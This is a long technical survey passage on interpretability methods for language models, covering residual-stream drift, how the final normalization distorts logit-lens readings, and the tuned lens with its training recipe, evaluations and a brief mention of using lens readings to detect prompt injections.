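Many studies of newer models report that hidden states at different depths are very similar, which would seem to leave little room for drift. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares layers in sixteen models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, using CKA, which scores two layers as similar when the same texts have similar states in both. The paper uses these scores to calculate an effective number of distinct layers, which was between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers.

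This doesn't mean that one readout fits every layer. CKA subtracts the average state and ignores rotations, so both the displaced and the rotated toy states would score 1 against the final ones. The low effective numbers also follow largely from how the residual stream works. Every state contains all the earlier updates, so the effective number would stay below 2 even if each layer's update were unrelated to all the others. Gemma 3 12B looked like the one exception among the sixteen models until Gahtan and colleagues corrected for an outlier, an unusually long vector at the first token position.

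Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured drift in the vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in four models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each concept's vector was the average state on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. A concept's vectors in neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, or an angle of 26 to 28 degrees, and the similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors built from randomly chosen texts drifted at the same rate, so the drift is a property of the whole residual stream, not of the concepts.

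The pattern of similarities among all the concepts hardly changed, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Gangloff then fitted one rotation-like map between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and tested it on the rest. Across a gap of four layers, the map raised the cosine similarity from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91. This is close to the rotation example, where the concepts keep their arrangement but change orientation, and one matrix per layer can largely undo that kind of change. Gangloff warns that because the same texts were used at every layer, the layers share sampling noise, which may inflate both results.

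Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found larger rotations over longer spans of layers. The study covers 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. It divides each model's depth into zones according to how well the states separate sentences that express a concept from matched sentences that don't. A concept had 2.2 zones on average. The concept's direction at the start of its main zone had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285 with its direction at the end, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have left the similarity at 0.970. The paper's second version withdrew several claims from the first, but this result is its central finding.

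*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) splits the best linear map from one layer to the next into a rotation and a remainder that changes lengths and angles. Rotation accounts for most of the map in both models tested, and the first layer reshapes the residual stream three to five times as much as any later layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. They scored each matrix on a scale where 1 means pure stretching and about 0.016 means pure rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. In OLMo 3 7B, the middle layers scored 0.95 before training and 0.65 after, so training introduces much of the rotation. These scores can't be converted into angles of rotation for stored concepts, because a Jacobian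 also covers directions that real states hardly use.

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned-lens translators for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared the directions along which neighbouring translators make their strongest corrections. These directions changed fastest near the bottom and top of the network, and the final stretch of fast change covered about the last fifth of the layers. This pattern matches the break near the output in Pythia 12B. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the final token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final stretch.

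Almost all of this newer evidence concerns direction, so a large displacement in any of these models would not change the results. Gahtan et al. and Gangloff subtract averages, Henry takes differences between two sets of sentences, a Jacobian doesn't change when a constant is added, and Lombardo et al. set aside the translators' offsets.

### Turned towards the output or added late

If drift were only rotation, the answer could be present at every layer, but in a different direction from the one used at the output. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested this on 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, using the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model. Concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer, close to Gangloff's figure for much larger models. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary text without reference to the concepts, explained 93% of their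 arrangement at the next layer, compared with 76% when assuming no movement.

Rotation did not produce the answer itself. Over the last few layers, the best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change, and the states grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can cause. As a check, Oskin inserted a rotation between two layers, and the same method recovered it fully. Oskin also cites Bhattacharya and Kolli's measurements of six instruction-tuned models, in which the part of the change that rotation can't explain peaked at the final layer.

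According to Oskin, the middle layers keep their content away from the unembedding columns because attention averages vectors from different positions. If those vectors carried next-token predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. Turning the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. The difference almost vanished when each position kept its own vector without averaging. The orientation of the middle layers otherwise seems arbitrary. When two models trained from different random starting points were aligned by their output directions, they stored their concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart.

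In Oskin's models, the logit lens first settled on the final token at layer 9.2 on average. The lens settles late partly because the model writes the answer into the output directions late, which complicates the case against the lens. But the late layers compute what they add from earlier states, so a learned map may be able to predict the addition before the model makes it, even though no rotation of the earlier state contains it.

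## What the final normalization does to a mid-depth state

The logit lens passes every state it decodes through the model's final normalization. This step discards the state's original length, multiplies its coordinates by gains that training fitted to last-layer states, and shrinks all the other coordinates when one is very large. All three effects change how confident an early-layer prediction looks.

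### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a state $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gains $\gamma$ and the constant vector $\beta$, which belongs to the model and has nothing to do with the tuned lens's learned offset.

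RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean and usually has no $\beta$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma .$$

If all gains are 1, the output of either formula has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 40 for the 1,600 coordinates of the largest GPT-2. The division is the only nonlinear step. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the mean subtraction, the gains and the constant can all be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, but that the model has to compute the division separately for each state.

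### Short early states, long late ones

The states (1, 1, −1, 0) and (10, 10, −10, 0) differ tenfold in length, but RMSNorm with unit gains turns both into (1.15, 1.15, −1.15, 0). The lens therefore rescales a short early vector to the same length as a final one, and these two states give identical logits.

The length of the last hidden state doesn't affect the model's own output either. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves that training can't reduce the loss just by rescaling this state when the model has a final normalization. Without that normalization, the loss pushes the state's length up.

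Residual streams usually get longer with depth. Adding an update $u$ to a state $h$ gives

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|^2,$$

so even an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it. Forty-eight updates, each as long as the initial vector and all at right angles to one another, would make the stream 7 times longer. If they all pointed the same way as the initial vector, it would be 49 times longer. To keep the length constant, a layer has to write partly against the existing stream. That is hard to do precisely, because the layer receives only a normalized copy. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), a layer can match the stream's length only on average, so it overshoots or undershoots for tokens with unusual lengths.

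In GPT-2 XL, the state's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers.

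These figures are hard to compare because they cover different stretches of the network, and the first token of a text can distort an average. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's state grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. First-token states are typically almost ten times as long as those of other tokens.

This growth does not directly affect a logit-lens reading unless the state is so small that $\epsilon$ matters, because the lens divides each state by its own size.

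### Gains learned for the last layer

The gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others, which can change the lens's top token. Suppose the normalized state is (1.15, 1.15, −1.15, 0), and token A's logit is the first coordinate while token B's is the second, so the two tokens tie. Gains of 2 and 0.5 on those coordinates change the logits to 2.31 and 0.58, which gives A a probability of 85%. Training may have produced these gains because the first coordinate tends to be small in last-layer states. If that coordinate is already large at a middle layer, the same gains exaggerate it.

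The first logit-lens plots didn't have this problem because they left out both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. nostalgebraist took the states after LayerNorm "but before the learned point-wise transformation", according to a technical note in *interpreting GPT*. Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens with the complete LayerNorm, which is now the standard form. The 2020 plots therefore show slightly different quantities from a standard logit-lens plot of the same GPT-2 model.

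How badly the final gains fit earlier states is an open question, but gains elsewhere in the network depend strongly on depth. Srivastava and Kanan examined the normalizations inside the layers of 16 language models from nine families. The gains before the feedforward steps grew with depth, and their direction also changed. In a two-dimensional projection for LLaMA-2 7B, they moved along an arc of about 143 degrees.

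About 99% of the coordinates followed nearly the same upward path, and the change in direction came from the remaining 1%, which were outliers. Multiplying all gains by a common factor makes the lens's predictions more or less confident but does not change the ranking of the tokens, as long as $\beta$ is zero. If the final gains behave like the others, any reordering of tokens would come mainly from a few outlier coordinates.

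### One large coordinate

Outliers also act through the division. Take RMSNorm with unit gains, and let A's logit be the first coordinate and B's the third.

- The state (1, 1, −1, 0) has a root mean square of 0.87. Its first three coordinates become ±1.15, the logit gap between A and B is 2.31, and A gets 91%.
- The state (1, 1, −1, 30) has a root mean square of 15.02. Its first three coordinates become ±0.07, the gap is 0.13, and A gets 53%.

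The evidence for A is the same in both states, but the large fourth coordinate makes the second reading almost even. LayerNorm has the same effect, reducing the gap from 2.41 to 0.16.

This calculation assumes that the unembedding ignores the fourth coordinate. If B's column also had an entry of 1 there, the outlier would add 2.00 to B's logit and B would win with 87% probability, so the reading would be confident and wrong instead of flat. An outlier present on every text would then favour B on every text, which is token bias.

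The mismatch can also make early readings too sharp. Suppose every last-layer state contains the outlier of 30. Training could compensate with gains of about 17 on the other three coordinates. If a middle state lacks the outlier, the lens still multiplies those coordinates by about 17, and the gap between A and B rises from 2.31 to about 40.

Models can tolerate large outliers because their weights adapt to them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that in a pre-norm model one coordinate can grow very large "without much altering what the next block computes". The outlier in the example above changes the normalized state a lot, so the claim can hold only if the next block's weights compensate. The logit lens skips that block and uses a readout whose weights compensate only for the last layer's outliers.

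Outliers are easiest to compensate for when they are constant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that very large activations can dominate a state's length while staying roughly the same across inputs. Normalization would then shrink the other coordinates by a similar factor on every text. The two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B, however, dominate the covariance, so they must vary between states. They can make the lens more confident on some texts than on others, even when the rest of the state carries equally strong evidence.

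Belrose and colleagues warn that such outliers are unevenly distributed across layers. If the readout relies on a particular outlier being present or absent, the lens's perplexity can make the state seem less informative than it is.

### Neurons that use the denominator

Some models use this shrinking effect to regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons", units in the last feedforward layer that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely into a few directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. This lengthens the state, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and the logits move closer together.

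To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in loss, once with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the denominator fixed removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B.

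Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. In their version of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages no longer changed the loss. The model had also become overconfident, and the average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

A logit-lens reading taken before the last feedforward step leaves out the entropy neurons. On texts where they are active, the reading can be more confident than the model's final output.

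The same arithmetic applies to any content that doesn't affect the logits. Normalization gives every state the same total length (before the gains), so the more of that length this content takes up, the smaller the logits are. If only 4% of a state's squared length lies in directions the unembedding reads, the logits are a fifth as large as they would be if all of it did. A middle layer can therefore hold a clear next-token prediction and still produce a flat distribution under the logit lens, because the state also carries a lot of other information, such as position or topic.

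### Own size or frozen size

Some analyses don't divide a middle state by its own size. They divide it by the size the model computed for the last state at the same position, a practice known as freezing the LayerNorm. With RMSNorm, the two choices are

$$\text{own size: } \left[\frac{h_\ell}{\text{rms}(h_\ell)} \odot \gamma\right] W_U, \qquad \text{frozen size: } \left[\frac{h_\ell}{\text{rms}(h_{\text{final}})} \odot \gamma\right] W_U,$$

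where rms is the root mean square. The frozen logits equal the own-size logits multiplied by $\text{rms}(h_\ell)/\text{rms}(h_{\text{final}})$.

If the last state is ten times larger than the middle one, freezing the normalization scale at the last state's value shrinks a logit gap of 4.0 to 0.4. If there are only two candidate tokens, the leading token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.60. It would fall to 0.72 with the 4.3-fold growth measured in GPT-2 small, and to 0.94 with Gemma-2-2B's 1.5-fold growth.

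The effect is much stronger over a full vocabulary. Suppose one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a logit 12 above all the others, which are equal. Its probability is 76%. Dividing the logits by ten lowers that to less than one in ten thousand and makes the distribution almost uniform.

The logit lens is meant to show what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing. A model without those layers would compute its final normalization from the mid-depth state itself, so the lens should normalize that state by its own size.

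Frozen-size normalization shows how much of the final logits the stream already contains. With a common denominator, the contributions of the embedding and every layer add up to the final logits, apart from constants. Researchers use this sum to attribute a prediction to individual components. A small early contribution correctly gives a small logit. But applying a softmax to the partial sum produces a distribution that the model would not output if it stopped there.

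Freezing has some empirical support. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) cites earlier observations that the spread of the residual stream's coordinates varies little between ordinary texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. Baroni and colleagues replaced every LayerNorm division in GPT-2 XL with division by a constant, and after fine-tuning the loss was only about 0.03 higher. Both results concern variation between texts at the same layer, so they would justify dividing all layer-10 states by the average size at layer 10, but not by the size at layer 47.

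Freezing LayerNorm's denominator is only approximate, even for attribution. Baroni and colleagues removed each attention head's output from the last state of GPT-2 small, let LayerNorm recompute the denominator, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the frozen estimate. The estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm, which has no denominator to recompute.

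The choice of denominator can depend on the software. For TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, an older documentation page (*transformer_lens.ActivationCache*) describes only the frozen size, even for the function it recommends for logit-lens analysis. The June 2026 source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026) recomputes the size for each intermediate state when that function reads the whole network.

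Both versions include the same example, which tracks the rank of " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a very small model. The ranks are identical, from 4,442 at the input to 6 at the end, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Probabilities, entropy and KL divergence do change. (The example leaves out the contribution of $\beta$. With it, ranks could change too, because freezing shrinks the state's contribution but not that of $\beta$.)

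### Why an early reading is flat

If the logit lens divides each state by that state's own size, small early norms can't by themselves explain a flat reading. The cause must be something else, such as the state's direction, an outlier or the gains. If the lens divides by a frozen size instead, small early states flatten the readings even when they point in the right direction.

The table uses the earlier example, in which A's logit is the first coordinate and B's is the third. The last state is (10, 10, −10, 0), and all gains are 1.

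| State | Probability of A, own size | Probability of A, frozen size |
|---|---|---|
| Last state (10, 10, −10, 0) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Short, same direction (1, 1, −1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| With an outlier (1, 1, −1, 30) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Content in other coordinates (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An entropy curve combines these effects in one number per layer. Entropy may fall across layers because the model has gathered evidence for a token, but also because an outlier has disappeared, existing evidence has turned towards the unembedding columns or, if the normalization scale is frozen, the residual stream has grown.

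Measures based on probabilities have the same weakness. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to study why models miscount letters in words. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual wrong answer. The difference rose in the last layers, which they interpret as suppression of the correct answer. But it would also rise if all the logits grew in proportion. Doubling the logit gap between two tokens from 1 to 2 raises the difference between their probabilities from 0.46 to 0.76, with no new evidence against the correct one.

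Datta and colleagues have other evidence for suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, they replaced the output of one last-layer attention head with its output from a prompt that the model answered correctly, and this made the model favour the correct answer less. They measured the effect using logit differences, which don't depend on the softmax.

Comparing a scale-sensitive measure with a rank-based one helps separate the effects of scale and direction. For Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* plots the KL divergence from the final output and the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's. Both begin to improve at about the same depth, near the middle of the network. A change of scale alone can't alter which tokens are in the top five, so the improvement in overlap must have another cause, possibly a change in the direction of the representations.

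## The tuned lens: a learned affine map for each layer (2023)

The tuned lens changes a mid-depth state before the final normalization. It can shift the state, rotate it and shrink an outlier coordinate, so it can act on all the distortions described so far. Belrose and colleagues built it from the logit lens in two steps and tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

### From the logit lens to the translator

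The smallest repair to the logit lens puts a constant vector in place of the missing later updates:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training chooses the offset $b_\ell$ separately for each layer. Since no constant can undo a rotation, Belrose and colleagues gave each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ as well:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = \text{Norm}[\,A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\,]\,W_U .$$

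The matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ form the translator for layer $\ell$. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

If the matrix is written as $A_\ell = I + W_\ell$, the translated state is $h_\ell + (W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$, where the bracketed term replaces the missing updates from the later layers. The logit lens sets this term to zero, as if those layers added nothing. With an offset alone, the term is the same vector for every text. The full translator lets the term depend linearly on the state.

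A translator can do more than convert an earlier representation into the output format. Suppose the state (1, 0) at a middle layer indicates that the text is about Paris, the second coordinate is the output direction for "France", and the later layers respond by adding (0, 3). A matrix $W_\ell$ that turns (1, 0) into (0, 3) adds the missing "France" component, so the tuned lens shows "France" many layers before the model writes it there. One can describe this as reading an early prediction or as doing some of the model's later work in advance, and the formula doesn't settle which description is better. However, the translator has no nonlinear step, and it handles one position at a time, so it can't use information that attention hasn't yet brought in from elsewhere in the text.

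The translator can also handle outliers, because it acts before the division. In the earlier example, a large fourth coordinate in the state (1, 1, −1, 30) cut the probability of token A from 91% to 53%. A matrix that sets that coordinate to zero brings the probability back to 91%.

### Training against the model's own output

For each layer, training looks for the translator with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution:

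$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's full output distribution over the vocabulary at each position, a method called distillation. Ordinary language-model training would instead use the token that came next as the target. Because the model's own outputs are the targets, the lens can be trained on any text without human labels.

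A lens could easily be trained to predict the true next token, but a probe trained on correct answers can become more accurate than the model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a small nonlinear network on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B to produce the right answer to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". The probe got 100% right at its best layer, while the model got 60.1%. The hidden states may have contained answers that the model failed to output, or the probe may have learned some answers from its labels, and the score doesn't show which. A lens trained on the model's own output gains nothing from answers the model doesn't give, and it has to learn to reproduce the model's errors.

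The direction of the KL divergence also matters, because it makes the loss lowest when the lens outputs the average of the model's final distributions over texts whose states the translator can't tell apart. This is the condition from the betting argument, under which nobody can profit from knowing how the lens errs.

Besides supplying a missing constant, the offset a translator learns can make the lens less confident. The three-token example from the discussion of drift, with unembedding columns A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−2, 0), shows how. Suppose a certain mid-depth state leads to the final state (1, 0), which predicts A, on 60% of texts and to (−1, 0), which predicts C, on the other 40%. The best possible reading of that state is the model's average output, 57% for A and 38% for C. This is hard to produce because the final normalization stretches any vector along the first axis to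 full length, which gives 94% confidence. But the translator can send the state to (0.2, −2.8), which points mostly away from B. After normalization, the lens gives A 58% and C 39%.

A hidden state may hold useful information that isn't yet a next-token prediction. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so its loss doesn't reward showing this information, and the lens can skip intermediate concepts and show the final answer instead.

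### The recipe and its cost

Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity with a zero offset, so training begins from the logit lens. The model's weights, including the final normalization and the unembedding, stay frozen. They train for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million in all, using stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum and a step size that falls linearly until the end of the run.

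A weight decay of $10^{-3}$ discourages large weights, but its effect depends on how the software stores the matrix. If the trainable part is $W_\ell$, decay pulls the translator towards the identity, and so towards the logit lens, whereas decay applied directly to $A_\ell$ would pull the matrix towards zero.

Where possible, the team trained the translators on each model's own validation data. BLOOM and GPT-2 have no public validation set, so the team used the validation set of the Pile, a large open text collection. For GPT-Neo, they kept the model's last layer as part of the decoder and trained the translators with a smaller step size. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

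*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with the same 250 steps and batch size. It uses them to check whether a fact stated in a model's written reasoning also appears in its hidden states.

Freezing the unembedding leaves far fewer parameters to train. With a state of $d$ coordinates and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, a translator has $d^2 + d$ parameters, while a new unembedding for the same layer would have $|V| \times d$, roughly $|V|/d$ times as many (about 31 times for the largest GPT-2). Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding, but this needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often ended with a worse perplexity.

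For very large models, even $d^2$ parameters per layer is a lot. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) restricts $W_\ell$ to the product of two thin matrices of rank $r$, which reduces the number of parameters per layer to $2dr + d$.

| Parameters for one layer | Translator | Rank-64 translator | New unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL ($d$ = 1,600) | 2.6 million | 0.2 million | 80 million |
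| Llama 3.3 70B ($d$ = 8,192) | 67 million | 1.1 million | 1,051 million |

Restricting the matrices to rank 64 reduces accuracy only slightly. On GPT-2 small, the average KL divergence over the layers was 0.600 nats at rank 64 and 0.543 with full matrices. The translators trained at rank 64 were different from the full ones, which were not close to rank 64 themselves. The best rank-64 approximation to a trained full $W_\ell$ kept only 59% of its squared size, and cutting the matrix down to rank 64 after training raised the error in the last layer by 54%.

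Very different matrices can therefore work equally well as translators, because they only need to have the same effect on the output for states the model actually produces. This makes the entries of a trained matrix weak evidence about how the model itself changes its representations from layer to layer.

### Perplexity and token bias

On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its curves also varied less between independently trained models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21, the tuned lens gave sensible top tokens much earlier. On BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues compared both lenses with and without the model's last layer in the decoder, and the tuned lens did better in both conditions. Retaining the last layer and learning a translator are separate corrections, and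 a lens can use both.

Token bias also fell far below the logit lens's 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B. This is largely a result of training, which minimizes the average KL divergence, an upper bound on token bias. Low token bias is therefore weak evidence of how well the lens reads any particular text. How much of an early reading comes from the offset is a separate question.

The tuned lens still leaves some error, which is largest in the early layers. In Pettyjohn and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, the rank-64 lens had an average error of 1.02 nats over the first four layers, compared with 0.043 in the last layer. Using full matrices didn't change this pattern. Some error is inevitable because most of the model's computation happens after the early layers, and no affine map can replace all of it.

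Part of the early-layer divergence may depend on the model's design. Lopardo and colleagues found higher early divergence in the version of OLMo-1B that shares one matrix between input and output. They ran the same comparison on two more pairs of models and found the same pattern in both. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which shares the matrix, had higher divergence in its early layers than Pythia-2.8B, which doesn't. Qwen3-4B, which also shares it, stayed above Qwen3-8B, which doesn't, up to about layer 10. These pairs are weaker evidence than the OLMo comparison because the two Qwen models differ twofold in size, and GPT-Neo and Pythia come from separate training projects.

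### Moving a translator to another layer or model

Translators also work on layers other than their own. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the extra cross-entropy loss when a translator trained on layer $\ell$ reads layer $\ell'$:

$$\text{penalty}(\ell \to \ell') = \text{loss}(\text{translator } \ell \text{ on layer } \ell') - \text{loss}(\text{translator } \ell \text{ on layer } \ell).$$

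These penalties are the losses that had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity in Pythia 12B. They were higher when a translator was moved from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them than when it was moved the other way, and the definition of the penalty may help to explain why. The layers without the outliers are the first few, whose states support worse predictions under any translator. Since the penalty is measured against the translator's loss on its own layer, moving a translator to an earlier layer would raise the loss even if every layer used the same format. At a later layer, the better states would offset part of the increase in loss from any mismatch.

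A tuned lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and applied them, with Vicuna's own unembedding, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the transferred lens did as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general web text, its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna-trained lens. At roughly four bytes per English token, that is 1.2 bits per token at the worst layer, which isn't negligible. The transferred lens was still much better than the logit lens.

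The team concluded that fine-tuning barely affects the representations that the lens uses. One base model and one chat model are weak evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, a single trained lens could serve a whole family of fine-tuned models.

Belrose and colleagues also used the readings to detect prompt injections, in which hidden instructions in the input hijack the model. They tracked the scores of the possible answers across the layers of Pythia 12B and flagged unusual trajectories. The detector was perfect or nearly so on five of nine question sets, and it usually beat the same detector built on the logit lens. But a simpler method that used only the raw states of the middle layer, with no lens, was just as good on those five sets and better on two others, so detecting an attack doesn't require translating the states into words.

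### Two tests of whether the lens uses what the model uses

A low KL divergence shows that the lens's prediction is close to the model's, but the lens may rely on different features. For example, if texts about France tend to contain accented letters, a translator could use a trace of the accents to predict "Paris" while the model relies on something else. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing the hidden states and comparing the effect on the lens with the effect on the model.

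Their causal basis extraction searches for the directions in the residual stream that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$ from a state, they replace the state's component along $v$ with its average over many texts. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is the resulting change in output:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(\text{erase}(h, v))\big)\big].$$

The search finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The team then gives each direction a second score by erasing it from the model's states at that layer, at every position of the text, running the remaining layers, and measuring how much the model's final output changes.

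At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly and the model weakly, a pattern that would suggest the lens relied on a spurious feature. Even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model makes some use of directions that the lens practically ignores.

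The other test measures whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in the hidden state. A direction could affect both outputs but make "dog" more likely in one and "cat" more likely in the other. The team takes the ten most influential directions at a layer and swaps that part of the state for the corresponding part from a different text. For both outputs, they compute the change in every token's log probability, weight the tokens by their final-layer probabilities before the swap, and take the cosine similarity of the two sets of changes. They call this stimulus–response alignment.

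In an example with three tokens, the lens and the model both start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After the swap, the model's probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the lens's are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The first token's probability halves in both, but the lost probability goes to the second token in the model and the third in the lens. The alignment is therefore 0.64, compared with 1 for identical changes.

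In Pythia 160M, the tuned lens had somewhat higher alignment than the logit lens at every layer. For both lenses, alignment was higher at later layers than at earlier ones.

These results are good evidence for the later layers and much weaker evidence for the early ones. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so only a quarter of the computation remains at layer 18, and a lens that predicts the output well almost has to depend on features similar to the model's. Near the input, erasing a direction also changes what attention later copies from one position to another, which a translator that reads only one position can't detect. The falling alignment is consistent with this, and it occurs where the tuned lens differs most from the logit lens and its readings most need support. Both tests start from directions that the lens uses, so they can't find features that the model depends on but the lens never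 picks up. They also don't measure how much of an early reading comes from the state rather than the fixed offset.

Billa's experiments give another reason for caution about information that only a trained readout can find. The prompts included sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". By layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear probe produced the right continuation 91% of the time, while the logit lens scored zero until layer 18. Billa then tried to change the model's answer by adding a vector to its state, which had no effect at layer 13 but worked well at layer 24, where the logit lens also showed the answer. The model may still use the information at layer 13, since its later layers must compute the answer from something. But the failure there shows that a probe's success is a poor guide to where a simple intervention will work, whereas the plain logit lens was a fairly good guide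 in this model.

Readable output also doesn't show that the model uses the decoded information. Belrose and colleagues took vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model, decoded each into its top tokens and scored how similar in meaning the tokens were. For one set of attention weights, the tuned lens raised the average score from 0.075 to 0.124. It raised the score for randomly shuffled weights almost as much, from 0.070 to 0.116. Most of the added coherence therefore came from the lens, but anyone who saw only the results for the real weights would have attributed it to the model.

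### Linear shortcuts fitted by regression

Another group reached a similar idea in the same month. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, looked for the matrix that best turns the states of one layer into those of a later one:

$$\min_{A}\; \sum_{s} \big\|A\,h^{(s)}_{\ell} - h^{(s)}_{\ell'}\big\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression without an offset, and it can map between any two layers, not only to the last. The team fitted it without gradient descent, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, far less data than the tuned lens's 65 million tokens. They saw needing less computation as the main advantage over the tuned lens and left a comparison of accuracy to later work.

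In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from a mapped early state matched the model's final top token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, mapped states matched it more often than unchanged states by over 20 percentage points. The gain was even clearer in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Unchanged states from its first ten layers almost never gave the final answer, while mapped states gave it more than a quarter of the time from layer 3 onwards. When the team judged BERT's top five tokens by hand, 85.4% fitted the sentence with the mapping and 52.8% without it.

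The maps also save computation by letting a model stop early, once its provisional prediction reaches a set confidence level. With them, a 24-layer GPT-2 can skip an average of 3.3 layers while keeping 95% agreement with its full output, compared with 1.4 layers when the hidden states are left unchanged.

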